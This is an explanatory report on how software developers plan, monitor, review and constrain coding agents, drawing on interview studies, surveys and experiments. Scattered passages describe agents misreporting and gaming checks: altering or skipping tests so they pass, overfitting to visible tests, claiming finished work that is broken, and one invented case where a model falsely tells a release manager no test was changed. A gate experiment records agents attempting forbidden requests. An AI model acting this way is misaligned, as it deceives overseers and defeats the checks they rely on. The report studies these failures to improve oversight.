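Developers can also reduce the work of writing instructions. Agents helped write the two longest plans that Huang and colleagues observed, and developers can record facts that apply to every task once, in an instruction file. Steinberger's prompts became much shorter in 2025 after he switched to Codex, which he found read many more files before starting work. Often one or two sentences and an image were enough. If an agent could find the change-of-address function itself, the developer could leave out the line about it, but would still need to state the unwritten rule about refunds.

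It is less clear how much work planning saves overall. Developers on Reddit associated stronger plans with fewer rounds of correction, but these are their own impressions. Park and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether putting more effort into planning reduces later correction.

Detailed planning is also a poor choice for developers who, like Steinberger, find out what they want by trying what the agent builds. For user interfaces, he often starts with a request that he calls "woefully" under-specified and refines the result as it appears in his browser. If the agent guesses wrong about a page's layout, he can see the mistake immediately and replace it easily. But if it guessed wrong about refunds, the mistake might go unnoticed until the shop had paid some customers twice.

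## Watching, reviewing and correcting the agent's work

Even with a good plan, a developer still has to check what the agent did with it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for an hour each in July and August 2025 about how they oversee their agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, though on separate teams. Developers at other firms were often reluctant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. Thirteen participants had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents daily.

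The researchers identified four forms of oversight: control set in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards. They had asked developers what they did before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect the interview questions. Developers put very different amounts of effort into the four.

### Four forms of oversight

Developers control an agent in advance through settings and standing instructions. One participant kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another called the instruction file their most important asset. Others left the settings at their defaults. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked, partly because they relied on prompts and seldom wrote standing instructions. One participant could not choose the model because another team had set up the agent.

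In joint planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan and divide up the task, and the developer sometimes writes the crucial lines of code. Developers can find it hard to judge how much detail the agent needs. One participant gave the example of asking for a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may write code for only that trip, when the developer wanted a general setting for the length of a stop.

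Participants rarely monitored agents during a run. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and the few who did only skimmed it. The researchers suspect this is because participants delegated small tasks, which leave little to watch. Participants also had reasons to distrust the agent's reasoning. One estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, while sounding very confident. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Steering a failing run often didn't work, so one participant would stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

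Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's code after it was written. How closely they read it depended on the software they were building. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration.

Review was hard because participants had not written the code. One spent a long time understanding a program just to change a font size. Each correction also required another review, since the agent might have changed unrelated code. Developers can reduce this work by committing the reviewed version before requesting a correction, so that Git shows only what the correction changed. They still have to judge whether those changes break existing code.

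### Shortcuts in review

Participants used four shortcuts to keep up with the agent. For example, some checked its plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, which is risky because agents sometimes do more than the plan includes. Some accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

Others skimmed. One participant read only each function's name and inputs, and questioned any function that seemed out of place. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. The diagram gives a quick overview, but if the agent has misunderstood the code, the diagram will contain the same mistake.

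The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but they knew too little Go to judge it. In a survey, this person could still truthfully report reading all the agent's code.

Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The researchers consider the shortcuts developers take a necessary adaptation when agents produce more than a person can examine. At first, one of them saw the shortcuts as risky, while another saw them as ways of coping. The interviews show why developers take shortcuts but not how many faults got through, because nobody checked the resulting code.

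Respondents reported the same pressure a year later in the survey by Wu and colleagues, where 56% said they inspected diffs and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code.

### Sheridan's model of supervisory control

Engineers studied a similar problem decades earlier in aircraft, power plants and undersea vehicles. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe supervisory control as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. They compare it to managing staff, who turn general directions into detailed actions and report back in summary.

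In this model, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed, the supervisor plans the work, instructs or "teaches" the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the experience. These steps form three loops. While monitoring, the supervisor makes small, very frequent adjustments. After intervening, they may instruct the machine again. Over a longer period, they use what they have learned to plan better.

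Park and colleagues used this model as the starting point for their study of 19 developers. Each participant worked on a task from their own project for about 40 minutes and then drew a diagram of how they supervise agents. The researchers built a first framework from eight sessions and tested it against the other 11, which led them to drop one stage and add a loop. They had shown participants Sheridan's model before the drawing exercise, which may have influenced the diagrams. The stages that differ from his are therefore better evidence than those that match. The final framework has seven stages:

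| Stage | What the developer does | Counterpart in Sheridan's model |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and criteria for success, which also serve as the agent's instructions | Plan, and the first round of teach |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes during the run | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | No separate stage |
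| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Part of monitor |
| Teach | Prompts the agent to correct its work | Teach, after an intervention |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | Part of intervene |
| Update assets | Records a lesson in an instruction file or another lasting resource | Learn |

The first round of teaching became part of planning because an agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language. The last stage changed because developers store what they have learned where the agent can use it, whereas in Sheridan's model the supervisor remembers it.

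A separate review stage has a partial precedent in research on supervisory control. Another 1984 report, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), lists discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a step between monitoring and intervening. But a developer also has to check the code after the agent finishes, because it may still be wrong.

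### One task through the loops

Suppose the developer of the online shop has a plan for the cancellation feature and gives the agent the first step, the rule that customers can cancel their own orders until the warehouse has packed them. The developer watches for a minute, sees the agent open the right files, and then plans the confirmation email while the agent works. If the agent had started to build a general system for order statuses, the developer would have stopped it and returned to the plan.

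The tests pass when the run ends, but in review the developer notices that the code never checks whose order it is, so any customer could cancel another customer's order. The developer prompts the agent to add the check (the teach stage) and goes back to monitoring or waiting.

At the second review the check is there, but customers who try to cancel a packed order see the message "Invalid state transition". The developer rewrites the message by hand and then reviews the result, because manual fixes need review too. Finally, the developer adds a rule to the instruction file requiring any function that changes an order to first confirm who owns it. The agent will read this rule before it starts on the cancel button.

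This small step needed three reviews. A developer who budgets for only one will underestimate the cost of delegation.

### Waiting while the agent works

Participants in the study by Park and colleagues distinguished waiting for the agent from monitoring it. One planned and delegated more work while waiting, and another sometimes watched YouTube. A third read the agent's output for a while, did something else, then returned and stopped the agent if anything seemed badly wrong.

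Intermittent supervision predates coding agents. Sheridan and Hennessy noted that supervision tends to be "intermittent more than continuous" and that one supervisor may serve many machines. But unlike a pilot, who knows what course the autopilot is holding even while looking away, a developer who looks away from an agent may return to find that it has taken an approach they never considered.

Some developers still watch agents work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily at a large technology company, including four software engineers. Ten often watched the agent, and 11 switched to other work while waiting. These figures suggest that developers watched more than the 2025 interviews indicated. Agents may have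 been running for longer by then, but the studies also differed in their participants and questions.

Watching an agent work seems to catch few mistakes for the attention it takes. One person interviewed by Pu and colleagues noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it, but participants mostly found the record of an agent's work hard to follow. Another participant often missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Turning to other work during a run was also difficult, because nobody could predict whether the run would take seconds or an hour, and people lost their concentration by switching back and forth.

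A developer who stops watching gives up little control if the run is short and the changes are easy to undo. They give up more if the agent can delete data or email customers, because a review afterwards comes too late to stop it.

Better tools might make watching more useful. Pu and colleagues built an assistant that runs alongside the agent and points out decisions the agent has made without instructions. In a trial with 16 people, it helped participants notice what they had left out of their prompts but increased their mental workload. Some developers on Reddit have automated part of the watching. One uses other agents to detect when an agent gets stuck. Another has a program that passes messages between two agents. If anything unusual happens, it stops them and alerts the developer.

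Developers also start more agents while they wait for one to finish. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), participants did this consistently, and three heavy users spent 80% to 100% of their coding time running agents in parallel. However, each extra agent produces another change to review, so developers may later spend the time they gained on checking.

### Checking at the end

When review is a separate stage, developers do much of their checking after the agent has finished. A finished feature is easier to try out than a half-written one. One participant in the study by Park and colleagues first checks how many tests pass and then uses the feature at random to try to break it. However, the developer has to find any early misunderstanding in a larger change.

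In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of respondents found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, according to 41%.

Review can therefore be tiring even when delegation saves work. In the same survey, 83% of respondents said that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents said this but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Understanding and reviewing code they had not written was the activity most often rated this way.

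The Reddit discussions also centre on review. When Park and colleagues coded their first 30 threads, they collected 366 passages about review, compared with 73 about monitoring and 74 about waiting. Developers may write most about whatever gives them trouble.

### Prompting again or fixing by hand

When developers find a fault in the agent's code, they can prompt the agent again or correct the code by hand. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues made the fix themselves when it was simple, when doing it by hand was faster, or when they expected further prompting to be inefficient. One developer on Reddit found it "mentally much less taxing" to write the code than to keep asking for the same result.

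The choice between prompting again and fixing a fault by hand depends on the fault's cause as well as its size. One participant said that most of their follow-up prompts supplied something they had forgotten to mention. Prompting again makes sense then, because the agent can apply the missing information wherever it is relevant. In the cancellation example, the agent needed to be told that ownership checks were required, while the badly worded message was quicker to fix by hand.

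If the agent has chosen the wrong approach, more corrections may make things worse, since the agent can build on its earlier assumptions. The developer can instead discard the work, revise the plan and start a new session. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of respondents often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. If the same fault keeps returning, a written rule or an automatic check may save more time than another prompt or manual fix.

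Developers may also correct code by hand for reasons other than speed. One Reddit user rewrites most of the important comments in the code so that human reviewers can follow it. Another still writes the difficult architectural parts because doing so forces them to understand what the agent is building.

Nobody has measured how well developers choose between prompting an agent and making a change themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators who distrust an automated system spend extra time checking it, and beyond some point prefer to do the task themselves and do it more efficiently. But Sheridan and Hennessy also cite an experiment in which relatively inexperienced operators chose a computer's help even though the available evidence showed that they could do the task better and faster alone. A developer who is used to prompting could similarly ask an agent for a one-line change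 that would be faster to make by hand.

### Passing review to another agent

Developers can also have a second agent review the first one's work. In the Reddit threads, Park and colleagues found that developers delegated review to agents more extensively than any other stage. Some choose a reviewing model from a different company because they think each model misses different problems. Others run separate reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, because a single review of everything tends to produce generic advice. In one arrangement, the reviewing agent sends problems back to the agent that wrote the code, and they repeat this until the reviewer finds no more.

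Using another AI tool to review agent-written code is probably less common than these threads suggest. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 12% said they relied on one, while 21% said they relied on another developer.

An AI reviewer can approve a wrong change. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests for the task, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' checks. The reviewers could run commands and write their own tests. The best model accepted 67% of the wrong changes at the lowest of three effort settings and 45% at the highest. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected the change in only 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes.

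Such a reviewer is still worth its average cost of about nine cents per review, but it misses too many faults to replace other checks. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django changes that pass the usual tests fail the stricter ones. At that rate, 600 changes would include 100 wrong ones, and the best reviewer would let through 45 of those and most of the correct ones. The share of wrong changes would fall from about 17% before review to about 9% after it.

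These figures may understate how well AI reviewers perform. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. The researchers also chose changes whose faults the usual tests had missed, and they did not compare the AI reviewers with human ones. Shen's company makes a tool that requires an AI review before developers upload code, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the poor result.

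The evidence for using a different model as reviewer is mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from combining models. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model. These results suggest that developers should consider a second reviewer's ability as well as its origin.

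*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should mostly leave review to agents. In its account, people who review agent-written code end up approving it because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. The paper proposes that an independent agent review the code, with people stepping in only if an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

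The shortcuts developers described in 2025 support the first part of this argument, but the proposed solution is less convincing. As with ambiguous instructions, an agent cannot flag a problem it has not detected, so a fixed risk threshold is the more dependable of the two triggers.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, whereas human reviewers also asked questions to understand it and shared knowledge. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of the human reviewers'. They may find it easier to ignore a machine than a colleague, so the low adoption rate doesn't prove that the AI reviewers' suggestions were bad.

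Some developers on Reddit have agents check for obvious mistakes, failed tests and departures from the specification, and then review the result themselves.

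## Tests, type checks, version control and written rules as limits on agents

Few developers have time to read everything an agent produces, so they also rely on checks and limits that work without their continuous attention. Type checkers and tests detect some errors, version control makes changes easier to undo, and permissions block certain actions, while instruction files can only make errors less likely.

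### One change and four errors

The developer now has to add free delivery on orders of £50 or more to the online shop. The developer commits the current code and gives the agent its own branch and working copy, because a second agent is redesigning the account pages. The agent can edit this copy and run the tests, but it cannot reach the internet or the live database. Rules in the instruction file require it to run every check before finishing and to leave existing tests alone. The developer has also written a test that passes only if an order of exactly £50 gets free delivery.

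The agent's change contains four errors. First, it takes the order total from the web page as text and passes it to a function that needs a number. The type checker reports the mismatch before the program runs. Without that check, the shop's code might have joined a £42.00 order and a £4.95 delivery charge into "42.004.95" instead of adding them.

The agent then gives free delivery only to orders above £50. The type checker reports no error, because any comparison of two numbers is valid code. The developer's test fails, and the agent corrects the comparison.

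While looking for the cause of that failure, the agent adds a line that copies each customer's name and address into the program's log, and leaves it there. All the checks pass because the prices are right. The developer notices the line in the diff and deletes it.

The last error is in the request itself. The shop's manager never meant the offer to include garden furniture, which the courier charges £40 to deliver, but did not tell the developer. The code does what the developer asked for, so neither the guardrails nor the review catches the mistake. The shop finds out when the courier's bill arrives. Because the change has its own commit, the developer can undo it in minutes, but the shop still has to pay the bill.

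Other checks could have caught more. A linter rule could have forbidden writing customer records to the log, and a test could have put a garden bench in the basket, but someone would have had to think of each check beforehand.

### Type checkers and linters

A type checker doesn't need to run the program, so it also covers code that no test reaches, but it can't detect a wrong number that has the right type. A linter catches only the faults it has rules for.

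Both tools usually report the line at fault, which gives an agent something specific to fix, but the agent can still leave the error unfixed. *Opera* (2026) describes a run in which the checker for TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, reported two errors in one file. The agent fixed one, then drifted into searching another file while the other error remained. Another model, acting as a critic, had to point the agent back to it. Developers can guard against this by blocking merges until the checker reports no errors.

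An agent can also silence the checker with a suppression comment, which makes the checker ignore a line of code. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), which describes a tool for adding types to older software, agents insert these comments when they cannot fix an error without changing what the program does. Using the comments this way is sensible because they mark real bugs for a person to review. An unexplained suppression comment in an ordinary diff deserves a close look, though, because the check will pass whether or not the code is right.

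Field studies provide little evidence about type checking. Huang and colleagues listed how each developer they observed verified an agent's work: trying out the interface, reading diffs, using debuggers and running commands. They did not mention type checkers, though some of those commands may have run type checks, and many code editors run them automatically. No field study seems to have measured how many of an agent's errors type checkers catch in professional work.

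There is slightly more evidence on linters. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters had a lasting increase in warnings from tools that inspect code without running it. A warning limits an agent only if someone acts on it or the project blocks merges of code that triggers it.

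### Tests and what a pass proves

One developer on Reddit, quoted by Park and colleagues, uses a hook, which is code that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, to run the most relevant test after every edit. The agent therefore receives any failure before it makes "three more edits on a broken base".

Five of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed tested more systematically when they used agents. One of them had the agent generate tests for every change to reinforce a habit of test-driven development. Developers still did some testing by hand, including clicking through interfaces and checking databases and remote applications. Reliable automated tests for these can take a lot of work to write, so a developer who looks only at test results may miss faults there.

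Existing tests may not run the code an agent adds. Milanese and colleagues cite a study of 4,882 pull requests by agents, in which existing tests ran 61.5% of the added lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. Where agents changed both code and tests, their tests increased this share in only about a third of the Java pull requests and a quarter of the Python ones. A test can also run a faulty line without checking the result that is wrong.

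Some developers accepted passing tests as proof. One of them, interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, agreed the test cases with the agent and then looked at the results, because this was easier than going through the code. In a later survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of respondents relied on automated tests or on checks that run whenever someone submits code.

Another interviewee argued more carefully that developers can treat the code as a black box if people review the tests, take full responsibility for them and make sure they capture everything the product manager or designer wants. When requirements change, developers would update the tests and have the AI regenerate the code. The argument is sound if the tests do capture everything, but that is very hard to achieve. For the free-delivery change, the tests would have to cover garden furniture and the contents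 of the log as well as the price, and limit how slow or expensive the program could be.

An agent that can see the tests may also write code that fits them too closely, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls visible-test overfitting. In the shop, an agent could pass the developer's test by adding a special case for exactly £50 and still get the general rule wrong. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if an agent can run its checker while it works, a passing score does not mean it built what was asked for. A developer can reduce this risk by hiding a few tests from the agent.

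Many faults are found only after the agent has submitted its work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 475 merged pull requests by agents and found that 214 had changed between submission and merging. The most common type of revision was fixing a functional bug, which occurred in 102 of the 214. Whatever checks the agent ran before submission had missed those bugs, though automated checks may have caught some of them afterwards.

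### When the agent writes both the code and the tests

The main weakness of testing with agents is that an agent can make the same mistake about a requirement in both the code and the test. If orders of £50 or more should get free delivery, an agent could write code that gives it only to orders above £50, and a test that checks that a £50 order is charged for delivery. The test would pass, but it would show only that the code and test agree.

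In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) had four agents work on small web programs, with and without a one-page instruction file, and checked the results with tests that the agents could not see. One rule in the file required an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request, for any operation that a caller might retry. Codex CLI applied this rule to parts of the program where the task had not mentioned a key, although another rule required agents to implement exactly what each task specified. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

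Dhuri considers the agent's reading of the rule defensible, so this was a misunderstanding rather than an attempt to cheat. The 11 steps came from only four programs, in which later steps inherited the first mistake, and each combination ran once. The result shows how a truthful report of passing tests can mislead a developer, but not how often this happens.

Many of the test files that agents write during a task contain few real checks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on 500 reported problems in Python projects. For each of the five models they could compare, the test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions, which fail if a condition is false. On tasks that it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and five assertions on average.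 Printing a value helps an agent see what the program is doing, but a wrong printed value does not make the test fail.

Models that wrote more tests did not tend to solve more problems either. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the problems, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The researchers then prompted two models to write new test files and two others not to. The number of problems each model solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens (units of text the model reads) when told not to write tests, but solved 13 fewer problems. The data do not rule out a real loss of several percentage points. The agents could still run each project's existing tests, so the experiment does not show that agents can do without testing.

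Tests that are kept in the finished project look better. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that had no detectable agent involvement, all from 391 Java repositories. The tests added with agents' help were more likely to explicitly check the outcome, and the researchers found no difference in how much of the changed code the tests ran. People had usually had a chance to review and correct these tests, whereas the files that Chen and colleagues studied were often temporary aids.

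A test can still be a weak check if it replaces too much of the real program. A mock is a stand-in for a component, such as a fake payment service that accepts every card. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Mocks make tests faster and keep them from charging real cards, but a test with a mock can pass even when the real service would reject the request.

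A test can also go out of date without failing. In a benchmark that Milanese and colleagues cite, three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but didn't check the new behaviour. Agents respond mainly to failures, and these tests don't fail. Among the merged pull requests, those with agent involvement added tests more often than the others but modified and deleted them less often. This could mean that agents leave sound tests alone or that they neglect outdated ones.

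More seriously, an agent can change a test so that it passes. *The Verification Horizon* calls this "test-oracle tampering", which includes altering expected results and skipping tests. The grading guide in *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, also treats tests that cannot fail and claims of success without a passing run as cheating. The guide does not count a changed test as cheating if the task called for the new behaviour. Developers have to make the same judgement when they see a changed test in a diff. It is not known how often agents weaken tests in professional work, because a count of modified tests does not separate weakened tests from legitimate updates.

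The best protection is for a person to decide the expected results, as the developer did for the £50 order. Ververs and colleagues (2026) found a similar division of work, in which people defined the evidence and agents ran the checks. Agent-written tests can still help an agent find a fix, even if they aren't good enough to prove that the fix is right. In *REAgent* (2026), many tests that models derived from requirements were wrong, but using them still helped agents resolve more problems.

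### Commits, branches and separate working copies

Version control limits how much work an error can spoil, provided developers commit before the agent starts and after each change they accept. Small commits let them undo one bad change and keep the rest, but version control does not detect errors in the code.

In the study by Huang and colleagues, two observed developers and two survey respondents described using version control to return to earlier code. Two observed developers and four respondents used it to merge work from several agents. Of the 99 respondents, 31 mentioned using more than one agent.

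Agents working in the same folder can overwrite each other's changes or a person's. In one observation, a developer was annoyed when an agent modified a file he was editing. Git worktrees can prevent this by giving each agent or person a separate folder, usually with its own branch, while sharing one project history.

Git reports a conflict when two branches change the same lines in different ways, but it does not check whether the changes work together. Suppose the agent working on the shop's account pages changes a shared function to return prices in pence, while the delivery agent's code still treats them as pounds. If the edits are in different files, Git merges them without reporting a conflict. The type checker finds no error because both prices are numbers, and each agent's tests passed on its own branch. A £1 order now has a price of 100 and gets free delivery. The developer can catch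 this by running the tests again after the merge.

The project history can also expose a weakened test, but only if someone reads it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes an invented case in which an agent must report on the tests before a release to 40,000 students. A commit with a bland message had changed a failing check to accept either 576 or 784 instead of only 576. One model read the code, ran the tests and reported a pass without opening the commit log. Claude Opus 5.5 then took over the session and noticed the loosened check, but told the person responsible for the release that nobody had changed the tests. Although this is only one constructed example, it shows why a developer should look at the diff of the test files and not rely on an agent's summary.

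### Restricted permissions and sandboxes

Version control cannot reverse every action, so developers also limit what an agent can reach. They can set permissions and run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts access to files and the network. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* experimented with agents in a sandbox because the agents' behaviour was hard to predict. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% restricted agents' access.

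Dhuri tested an enforced limit by placing a filter, or gate, between three agents and a mock service. The agents met temptations such as an expired access token next to a more powerful one that the task did not need. The gate used a fixed list of forbidden requests and no AI model of its own, so its blocking did not depend on how an agent interpreted its instructions. In 90 runs with the gate, agents attempted forbidden requests in five, and the gate blocked all 11 of those requests. In 45 runs without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in seven, although the service itself refused three of them. All five runs with blocked requests involved the same agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, so the rates are weak evidence about agents in general.

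A gate enforces only the limits that someone has listed. Dhuri's own experiment inadvertently let every agent read the access keys for four AI companies, and one run printed all four. No agent used another company's key, but the gate had no rule against it.

A sandbox does not check the work done inside it either. In the free-delivery example, the agent had permission to edit every file in which an error appeared. Restrictions can also block useful work, because an agent without internet access cannot look up a library's documentation. A developer who responds by granting unlimited access loses the sandbox's protection.

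### What instruction files can and cannot do

The model reads the rules in an instruction file along with the prompt, the code and the rest of the conversation, and may give them too little weight. A developer quoted by Park and colleagues said that written guidance can be "quietly deprioritised" as a session fills up, whereas a hook runs every time. Three of the developers observed by Huang and colleagues and 18 of their survey respondents used standing rules, for example to enforce project specifications or correct an agent's habits.

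In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. They took 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such files, averaging 641 words. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task with the developers' file, with an AI-generated file and with no file. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both kinds of file increased costs, the generated ones by around 20% on average.

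The agents did follow many of the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python projects, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests. But the codebase overviews in many of the files did not help them find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers limit the files to requirements that the project's ordinary documentation does not cover.

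Later work also found that context files had no effect on success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents on real pull requests and concluded that the agents failed because they could not implement the solution, not because they lacked knowledge about the repository. The evidence on how much work agents do is less consistent. The same paper reports that *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found shorter runs and less output with a context file, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents took more steps.

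These studies mostly measure whether an agent completes more tasks, but a developer who wants control may care more about how it completes them. An instruction file that gets an agent to use the right tool is useful even if the success rate stays the same. The results for uv suggest that agents will follow such files when the instructions are simple and specific.

Written rules are less dependable when they conflict. In Dhuri's experiment, the rule about idempotency keys conflicted with the rule to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI's average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the rules file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. All four agents received the same wording, so a team may need to retest a file that works well with one agent when it switches to another.

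Dhuri's experiment could not show whether written rules stop agents from crossing forbidden boundaries. An error in the script kept the gate on in every run meant to test this, both with the rules file and without any file. Agents attempted a forbidden request three times without the file and twice with it, too few to show a difference.

If a rule must hold every time, developers should enforce it with a permission or an automatic check where they can. For example, a shop can deny its agent access to the payment system, so that the agent cannot send refunds however it interprets its instructions. A rule such as "Write code that the next developer can follow" is harder to enforce this way. The developer can put it in the instruction file, but still has to read the diff to check whether the agent obeyed it.

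## The case for vibe coding

In the practices described so far, a person reads at least some of the agent's code. Some programmers argue that nobody needs to. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, named this approach "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025.

### From Karpathy's post to agentic engineering

In a post that the programmer Martin Fowler quotes in full in *Vibe Coding* (2026), Karpathy wrote that he could "forget that the code even exists". He dictated requests to Cursor, accepted every change without reading the diff, and pasted in error messages without comment. When the model couldn't fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and made no claim about software that other people depend on.

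In a reply that Willison (2025) published that March, Karpathy said that he rarely vibe coded fully and more often looked at the code and tried to learn how the pieces worked. Gizmodo's *Even the Inventor of ‘Vibe Coding’ Says Vibe Coding Can’t Cut It* reports that he also wrote nanochat, a compact program for training and running a chatbot, entirely by hand.

A year after coining the term "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy looked back on it in a post that gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that models in early 2025 were so limited that people mostly used vibe coding for fun projects and demos. By February 2026, programming through agents was becoming the default for professionals, "except with more oversight and scrutiny". He preferred to call the professional version "agentic engineering". As he described it, agents write the code 99% of the time, while developers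 direct them and oversee the result, aiming to gain speed without losing quality.

Other programmers had proposed names for much the same thing. Willison was using "vibe engineering" in December 2025, and Fowler calls it "agentic programming". All three names describe developers who let agents write the code but keep control. The person who coined "vibe coding" does not recommend it for professional software, and its strongest defence comes from others.

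### Four things people call vibe coding

The software engineer Addy Osmani complained in *Agentic Engineering* (2026) that vibe coding had become a "suitcase term" for everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined process with human oversight. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and other sources published up to September 2026, of which 239 helped to define the term. About 69% of those described vibe coding as turning natural language into code, 33% as development by agents with some autonomy, and 14% as development by end users or non-programmers, with some sources counted in more than one category.

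Four of the meanings in circulation give different answers for a professional who reads every diff but types no code:

| Meaning of vibe coding | Does this professional vibe code? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Not reading the code | No | They read every change. |
| Having the agent write nearly all the code | Yes | The agent types everything. |
| Working only in natural language | Partly | They give instructions in ordinary language but judge the result by reading code. |
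| Programming by non-programmers | No | They are a trained programmer. |

Not reading the code is closest to what Karpathy described as vibe coding. Willison, whom Wikipedia quotes, says that a developer who has reviewed, tested and understood every line is using the model as a typing assistant. *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)* (2026) makes a similar distinction between developers who understand every generated line and those who accept changes based on superficial results. Neither distinction clearly covers a developer who skims the diff and understands most of it.

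The share of code that an agent wrote is easier to measure than the other meanings of "vibe coding", so people often use it instead. Baumann and colleagues used it to label sessions as vibe coding. *Agentic Coding*, a blog post on the term's first year, reports that a quarter of the start-ups in one intake at the investor Y Combinator had codebases that were 95% AI-generated. That figure doesn't show whether the founders read their code.

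The natural-language meaning can be loose or strict. Siddeeq and colleagues' minimum definition is that a developer mainly states what they want in ordinary language and a model writes and revises the code. The professional in the table meets this definition because it doesn't specify how much the developer must review. One source in their review defines vibe coding more strictly, as relying exclusively on prompts and on judging how the program behaves, which would exclude anyone who reads diffs.

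In *Can you feel the vibes?*, Nolte (2025) observed a nine-hour hackathon for novices and teams of mixed experience. The teams produced working demonstrations, but the code was uneven in quality and some of it needed rework. This is useful evidence about beginners, who may be unable to judge the code, but weaker evidence about professionals who could read it and choose not to.

Huang and colleagues have the first meaning in mind, not reading the code, when they write that professionals "don't vibe".

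### Why a developer might stop reading

The argument for vibe coding starts with how long code takes to read. If an agent writes 3,000 lines a day and a developer can review 300 lines an hour, reading everything takes ten hours. A faster agent would only add to the backlog. *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury et al., 2025) quotes a developer who ended each day more mentally exhausted from being "in constant code review mode". Another had seen 400 lines of code grow to 3,000, which neither the developer nor the model could read any more.

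Defenders of vibe coding also say that reading code is an indirect way to find out whether software works. Users care about what a program does, and a developer can check that by running it. A programmer with 46 years of experience told Pimenova and colleagues that a vibe coder doesn't care what the code looks like, only that it behaves as expected. People already use compilers this way, and hardly anyone reads the machine code they produce.

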